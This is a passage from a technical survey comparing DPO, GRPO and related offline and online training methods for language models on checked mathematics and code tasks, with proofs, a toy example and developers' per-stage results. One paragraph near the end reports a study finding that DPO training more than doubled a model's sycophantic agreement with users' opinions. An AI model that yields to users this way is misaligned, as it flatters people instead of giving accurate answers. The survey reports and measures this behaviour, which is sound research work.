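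*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that the two objectives are not equivalent. The proof uses a test that allows a method to weight problems differently but requires it to treat a given pair the same way whatever else is in the group. GRPO fails this test. For example, the advantages of two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 differ by 2 in a group of two, but by only about 0.9 when responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 are added.

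That example uses graded rewards, but right-or-wrong rewards have the same effect. The advantages of a right and a wrong solution differ by $1/\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. This difference is 2 when the group contains only those two solutions, and 3.0 when it contains one right solution and seven wrong ones. It depends less on which solutions were sampled as groups grow, because $\hat p$ then approaches the solve rate, which is fixed for a given problem and policy.

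GRPO and DPO push the model in the same direction on a newly sampled pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, but they weight the pair differently. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) similarly distinguishes groups of two, which correspond to pairwise preferences, from large groups, which have a different objective.

DPO and GRPO also differ when the model makes several updates on the same solutions. DPO reduces a pair's weight as its margin grows, whereas GRPO keeps the advantage fixed and uses clipping to keep updates small. Gaikwad compares the objectives, not the course of training, so the proof doesn't show how much any of these differences affects accuracy.

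### How old pairs can mislead

The log-odds result depends on sampling solutions from the current policy. Once training changes the policy, the average over solutions sampled earlier no longer equals the gradient of any function of the solve rate. Training can then shift probability to a solution that appears in none of the pairs.

Suppose a problem has three possible solutions: a short correct one, a long wrong one, and a bare guess that is even shorter and also wrong. The model initially gives them probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. For simplicity, suppose training can change only the model's preference for brevity, $t$. Raising $t$ from zero multiplies the correct solution's probability by $e^t$ and the guess's by $e^{2t}$, leaves the long solution's unchanged, and then rescales all three to sum to one.

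Eight samples from the starting model do not include the guess 92% of the time, so suppose that every offline pair consists of the right solution and the long one. Its margin is then exactly $t$. With $\beta=0.1$, training goes as follows.

| Margin $t$ | Short, right | Long, wrong | Guess, wrong | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.69 |
| 1.95 | 78% | 11% | 11% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 47% | 0.9% | 52% | 0.51 |
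| 6 | 11% | 0.03% | 89% | 0.44 |

Training helps at first, but then the guess overtakes the right solution, and the solve rate falls to 11% while the loss keeps improving. The shrinking weight doesn't prevent this because it has only dropped from 0.050 to 0.035 by the last row.

With fresh samples, the guess starts to appear on the rejected side as it becomes more common. Pairs that reject the long solution push the model toward shorter answers, while pairs that reject the guess push it toward longer ones. At $t=1.95$, both wrong solutions are equally likely. If the reference model is also up to date, the two kinds of pair cancel on average and training settles there, with a solve rate of 78%, the highest possible for any $t$. GRPO and the plain policy gradient would settle at the same point, because every function in the earlier table peaks where $p$ does.

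Real models have billions of weights and can usually learn to avoid the guess without giving up brevity altogether. Fresh samples also don't prevent every failure. Lanchantin and colleagues reported a collapse into very short outputs in online runs with a fixed reference model, and this example doesn't explain that collapse.

### Coverage and limited models

Theorists discuss this failure in terms of *coverage*, or how fully the data include the solutions the trained policy might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need stronger coverage than online methods, because without it the offline methods can't reliably keep the policy close to the reference model.

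In the last row of the example, the KL divergence from the starting model has reached 3.8, almost all of it due to the guess. DPO's underlying objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, has fallen from 0.5 to −0.27. An online method can estimate the divergence from its own samples, 89% of which would now be guesses. The offline loss depends only on the solutions in its pairs, so it doesn't reflect this change.

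In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) accept that coverage contributes to the gap between offline and online training but give several reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. SimPO performs well on several benchmarks even though it has no reference model to stay close to. Online methods also do better on some problems where staying close to the reference model isn't particularly useful. This evidence comes mostly from preference tuning with learned rewards, so it may not fully apply to mathematics with a checker.

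Good coverage isn't enough if the model is too limited to fit all the pairs. Suppose the developer in the example collects unlimited pairs from the starting model. The guess is then the rejected solution in 2% of them, which is its true share of the wrong solutions, but the other 98% still favour brevity. The DPO loss is lowest at $t=\log(49)/\beta$, or about 39 for $\beta=0.1$, where the model almost always guesses. More offline data can't help, because the pairs reflect how often the starting model guesses, not how often the trained model does.

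Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse such limits in general by comparing DPO with the two-stage method of fitting a reward model to preferences and then optimising the policy against it. The table gives their results for unlimited data and perfect optimisation, with each method's policy scored by true reward minus the KL penalty.

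| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy can't** | The two-stage method does at least as well | Either may do better |

When the policy is limited but the reward model isn't, the two-stage method finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO may not, because it fits the policy to the preferences instead of maximising the reward. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO still falls short of the best policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble the true one. When both models are limited in exactly the same way, DPO and the two-stage method perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

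An accurate checker supplies the true reward directly, so the left column applies. A developer should therefore expect reinforcement learning to have an advantage whenever the policy can't fit every problem at once. But the analysis assumes a fixed reference model and Bradley–Terry preferences, which are occasionally reversed. In practice, a checker's verdicts are certain, and online DPO often refreshes its reference model, as in the log-odds derivation. The negative result for online DPO therefore doesn't contradict its good scores on mathematics.

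Shi and colleagues also find a gap that depends on the amount of data. Suppose a reward could depend on $d$ features of a response but depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error in their construction is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. For $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. DPO needs more data because training the policy directly obscures the simple structure of the reward. This particular advantage doesn't apply with a rule-based checker, since there is no reward to learn.

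### When checking is easier than solving

Swamy and colleagues asked why training a reward model on preferences and then training the policy online against it does better in practice than training the policy directly on the same preferences. The reward model contains no information beyond those preferences, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that, under ideal optimisation, the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

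They tested this on summarisation with the Pythia family of open models. They used DPO with the same settings both offline and online, so that the comparison wasn't also between two algorithms. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on the offline preferences, and paired the best with the worst. Online DPO did clearly better with the same number of training steps, even though it used no new human judgements.

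Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good answer is often simpler than producing one. A network can then learn the simple reward function from fewer examples than it would need to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning afterwards searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward function, a much smaller set than all policies. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, and that a much larger one was not clearly better.

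Mathematics and code fit the premise well, because comparing an answer with a recorded one, such as 6, is far easier than solving the problem. However, the puzzle largely disappears when a checker uses recorded answers or runs tests, because each verdict on a fresh solution adds information that the offline pairs didn't contain. Swamy and colleagues deliberately excluded this advantage of online training, and their explanation isn't needed to account for it. Their explanation may matter more for learned reward models that grade solutions where no rule-based checker is available.

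### Comparing the explanations with the experiments

The *fresh samples* explanation has the strongest support, since every run by Lanchantin and colleagues that used fresher solutions beat offline DPO. Even infrequent refreshes were enough, which suggests that pairs become harmful or useless gradually. Swamy and colleagues ran a control in which all the preference data came from the starting model's own summaries. Online DPO from that model roughly matched offline DPO, as expected when both train on samples from the same source. Online DPO starting from the offline-trained model improved on that model, so the benefit came from sampling from a model that had already changed.

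Fresh solutions helped even when the reference model was fixed, although theory suggests that a fixed reference model could hold training back. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that if repeated GRPO with a fixed reference model converges, the final solve rate can depend on how often the reference model solves the problem. But a final solve rate of 1 is almost always possible.

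*Training on every solution* seems to matter much less, since using all pairs gave little or no gain. Wu and colleagues ran GRPO with only two solutions per problem. The table compares this with using 16 solutions for a 7B Qwen model trained on MATH. Scores are average accuracy (%) over 32 attempts.

| Solutions per problem | Hours | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
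|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 47.2 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 23.1 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| 16 | 9.3 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 22.8 | 13.2 | 26.0 |

Across all five pairings of model and training set, the small groups used an eighth of the solutions and about a fifth of the time. They scored lower in 19 of 25 comparisons, and about one point lower on average. A developer could recover that much by using the saved compute to train longer.

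The experiment also compares two ways of weighting problems. A group of two yields a usable pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, which cancels the factor $1/(p(1-p))$ and leaves the equal weights of the plain policy gradient. Groups of 16 are closer to GRPO's usual weights. The similar scores suggest that the choice of weighting has little effect, although group size changed along with it.

*Exploration* could give online training another advantage, since a model that improves on some problems may begin to solve others. Suppose the solve rate of a hard problem is 1%. The starting model has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts. If the model instead spreads those attempts over eight visits, two at a time, and training on other problems raises the solve rate by one percentage point between visits, the chance is 52%. Wu and colleagues use this argument to defend small groups.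 It depends on progress on other problems carrying over to the hard one, because the hard problem contributes nothing to training until the model solves it once.

Their results suggest that exploration accounts for little of the gain on familiar tests and perhaps more of it on hard ones. With 16 solutions per problem, the 7B model's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 86% to 88%. On AIME 2025, that share rose from 25% to 34%, or about three more of the 30 problems. There was no offline run, so these figures can't show whether fresh sampling was responsible.

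*A changing set of usable problems* is a closely related explanation. Offline data leave out most problems that were too hard at the start, even if the model later becomes able to learn from them, and keep problems that it has since mastered. When Wu and colleagues replaced groups that contained no right–wrong pair with newly sampled ones, GRPO with two solutions per problem beat GRPO with 16 in a long run on MATH and took less time. This suggests that filling each batch with usable problems helps. Separating this effect from that of fresh solutions would require an experiment that resamples solutions but keeps the original set of problems.

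The form of the loss has little influence while the solutions are fresh, as expected from the derivation. It matters more when the solutions are old, and future policy approximation and Zhang and Zhang's method with a finite target showed their advantage in that setting. Fresh sampling corrects errors that an offline loss must be designed to prevent, so a developer who reuses solutions for a long time has more reason to choose the loss carefully.

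## How model developers combine checked pairs with online reinforcement learning

Developers who use both methods usually run DPO first and online reinforcement learning last. Their technical reports show gains from both stages. But the pairs often come from stronger models or a judge's ratings, and few developers have tested whether a model needs both stages.

### Where the pairs come from

Qwen2.5, whose smaller models appear in many of the experiments above, was trained on checked pairs before online reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the fine-tuned model wrote solutions to new queries in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following. Answer matching and code execution sorted these solutions into right and wrong, with further human and automated review. The developers ran one pass of DPO over about 150,000 pairs, then finished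 with GRPO, using a learned reward model that scored qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. They reserved the checker for the offline stage because reward models struggle to judge tasks with definite answers. Their account of this training does not give scores for each stage, so it does not show how much the checked pairs improved the model.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used a checker only for reinforcement learning, after training on preference pairs rated by GPT-4o. Several models answered each prompt, GPT-4o rated four responses on qualities such as truthfulness, and the highest-rated response became the chosen one. The 8B model trained on 271,409 of these pairs. PPO then trained the model on the GSM8K and MATH problems and on about 15,000 instructions that a program can verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The researchers also tried adding preference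 pairs aimed at mathematics and code, but these didn't improve the scores they targeted. GPT-4o had rated those pairs too, so the result is little evidence about checked pairs.

No single model in *Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) went through all three methods listed in the paper's full title: fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 76,000 mathematics problems and then on the 3,000 hardest, trained it with DPO, and merged several checkpoints. In the DPO pairs, the rejected solutions were the model's own wrong attempts, and the chosen ones were correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had often used pairs made entirely from a model's own solutions, but they report, without figures, that a much stronger model's solutions worked better on hard mathematics. They trained their 14B model with reinforcement learning (GRPO)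 straight after fine-tuning, without DPO.

Microsoft trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, using imitation, DPO and online reinforcement learning. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, gathered about 10 million solutions, many of them from DeepSeek-R1. An answer checker labelled the solutions, and GPT-4o-mini re-examined those marked wrong. The researchers trained the small model to imitate the correct solutions, then used the incorrect ones, which developers normally throw away, as the rejected side of DPO pairs. The pairs therefore took little extra work to build, but both sides came mainly from other models. The researchers considered DPO limited by its fixed dataset, so they then trained the model online with an answer checker.

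*Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference pairs built without checking whether the chosen response was right or the rejected one wrong. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The method, called *delta learning*, assumes that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. DPO on the pairs improved the model, whereas further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses alone made it worse. After DPO, the developers trained the model with a version of GRPO, using answer checkers, test suites and, for open-ended chat, a language model as judge.

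### What each stage added

The table gives accuracy (%) after each stage. The Olmo 3 rows are for the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering.

| Model | Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Light-R1 32B | AIME 2024 | 73.0 | 75.8 | – |
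| Light-R1 14B | AIME 2024 | 72.3 | – | 74.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | MATH-500 | 89.3 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |

DPO added more than online training in most of the rows that have both, but this doesn't make it the better method. DPO came first, when there was more left to gain, and its pairs included solutions from stronger models. The gain from online training also depends on when the developers stopped. Olmo 3 32B's first online run lasted 750 steps. Continuing to 2,300 steps raised the model's AIME 2025 score from 72.5% to 78.1%, and performance was still improving when the developers ran out of computing time. The extra steps did not change its LiveCodeBench score.

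Some of the gains are too small or too noisy to rely on. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's 6.7-point rise on AIME after DPO equals two more problems solved, averaged over three runs. Wen and colleagues found that one model's AIME scores could differ by more than 3 points between evaluations that used 16 or fewer solutions per problem, so they used 64. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's rise on MATH-500, about 21 problems, is better evidence that the DPO stage helped. Light-R1's DPO stage raised its AIME 2024 score but slightly lowered its AIME 2025 score, from 64.3% to 63.4%.

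Scores by stage can't show the effect of leaving a stage out, but two experiments that started online training from different models come closer. Lambert and colleagues trained on GSM8K, starting from a fine-tuned model and from the DPO model built on it. Both reached the same training reward, but the fine-tuned model had to move further from its starting point, and a stronger starting model usually gave better test scores. The developers of Olmo 3 similarly found that online training improved the model more after DPO than straight after fine-tuning. Neither experiment used pairs labelled by a checker, so the value of checked pairs as preparation for online training remains untested in these reports.

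DPO can also teach habits that mathematics and coding scores don't reveal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often versions of Olmo 3 7B gave in to a user's opinion. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through online training with checkers. Models trained only on pairs from the strong and weak Qwen models gave in more often than models trained only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

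### Keeping, replacing or dropping DPO

Developers still differ on whether to include a DPO stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps preference training. It compares offline DPO, online DPO, and a version of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length, and tries several ways of combining offline with online training.

The Mellum 2 models go from fine-tuning to a version of GRPO without a DPO stage in between. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt has a programmatic check, so the developers didn't need a reward model, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal. That is a good reason to prefer a checker to a reward model, but it isn't evidence against DPO, which could use the same checks. Of two Microsoft models from April 2025, Phi-4-mini-reasoning had a DPO stage, while the other, described in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), went directly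 from fine-tuning to GRPO on mathematics problems.

*OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO instead of online training to train an agent for research tasks, where every attempt involves many steps and online training is expensive. For each task, the developers paired each of the fine-tuned model's two highest-scoring attempts with each of its two lowest-scoring attempts, making four pairs. After they removed pairs with tied scores, about 21,000 remained.

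Olmo 3's unchecked pairs may not work as well elsewhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested pairs that combined the weaker Qwen3-0.6B with either Qwen3-32B or a 4B model, in experiments that included the small OLMo 2 1B. In most of the reported set-ups, the average benchmark score changed by less than 1%.

### Offline training without pairs

In January 2026, *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* argued for using neither pairs nor online training. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions from a version of DeepSeek-R1, then had the resulting model write eight solutions to each of 6,068 hard problems. They used Qwen3-32B to compare the answers with the recorded ones. They then removed problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, as well as very long correct solutions, which left 14,512 correct solutions and 15,703 incorrect ones.

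They trained on these individually with the loss that Oh and colleagues call Off-RL. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 solutions per problem. The AIME 2025 gain amounts to less than half a problem. Solutions became 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025, so the trained model uses more compute per answer.

The paper gives four arguments for working offline:

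- *Stability.* In online training, the model's output becomes its next training data, so errors can build on themselves. A fixed dataset breaks this loop.
- *Speed.* Machines that generate solutions don't have to wait for new weights or for the slowest solution in a batch.
- *Simplicity.* Generation and training become two separate jobs, each with standard software.
- *Reuse.* A developer can generate the solutions once and try many losses and learning rates on them.

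These engineering arguments are reasonable, but the developers did not run GRPO from the same fine-tuned model. Their results show that offline training can improve an already strong model, but not whether online training would have improved it more or taken longer.

They also concede two disadvantages. The best solutions in the fixed dataset limit what the model can learn, since it can't build on discoveries it makes during training. As the model changes, the solutions also become less typical of what it would write. The developers expect this mismatch to be small, because reinforcement learning after fine-tuning seems to alter only a small part of the network. But their run lasted only 800 steps, and the collapse that Oh and colleagues saw with Off-RL came much later in training.

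### Cost, memory and stale data

Lambert and colleagues published run times that allow a rough comparison of the compute used for DPO and online training. For the 8B model, DPO took 80 GPU-hours and online training took 520. For the 70B model, DPO took 1,216 and online training took 2,880. The DPO figures exclude generating and judging the responses, whereas the online figures include generation. Offline training also used less compute in the smaller experiments with DPO-VP and future policy approximation.

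Developers can also use the solutions they sample for pairs to help select problems for the online stage. The developers of Olmo 3 sampled eight solutions per problem from the 7B model after DPO and dropped problems with a solve rate above 62.5%. Wen and colleagues kept problems that a 7B model solved between 25% and 62.5% of the time. They also inspected problems that this model never solved and found that more than half had recorded answers that were wrong or that the checker couldn't handle.

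Hard problems require many samples in either setting. Xu and colleagues sometimes had to generate 128 solutions to find one that was right. They then kept every right solution and an equal number of wrong ones, so a group with only one right solution was reduced to one right and one wrong, as in a preference pair.

Offline DPO can save a lot of memory when the reference model and the solutions are fixed, because the developer can compute the reference log-probabilities in advance instead of keeping the reference model in memory. Lambert and colleagues did this for their 70B model, which they trained on 334,302 pairs. Two numbers per pair, at four bytes each, take up about 2.7 megabytes, while the weights of a 70B reference model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. In online training, developers can't compute these numbers in advance because the solutions don't exist yet. The PPO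 runs for *Tülu 3* used a policy, a reference model and a value function. Olmo 3's online method dropped the value function and the KL penalty, and without the penalty it didn't need a reference model either.

Long solutions reduce this advantage, since each pair contains two of them. Some of Light-R1's rejected solutions were over 32,000 tokens long, and the researchers had to split sequences across several GPUs to train on them.

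Online training doesn't always use the latest data. Lambert and colleagues generated solutions on some GPUs while training on others so that neither group sat idle, which meant the policy always trained on the second most recent batch. Repeating the online run for Olmo 3 7B with newer software cut its time from about 15 days to 6 and gave similar performance.

The long online run of Olmo 3 32B is the best evidence in these reports that online training can reach better results than offline training, though no developer ran an offline method for as long on the same model. Semi-online training is a compromise that lets a developer generate solutions in bulk, and it lost no accuracy in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.
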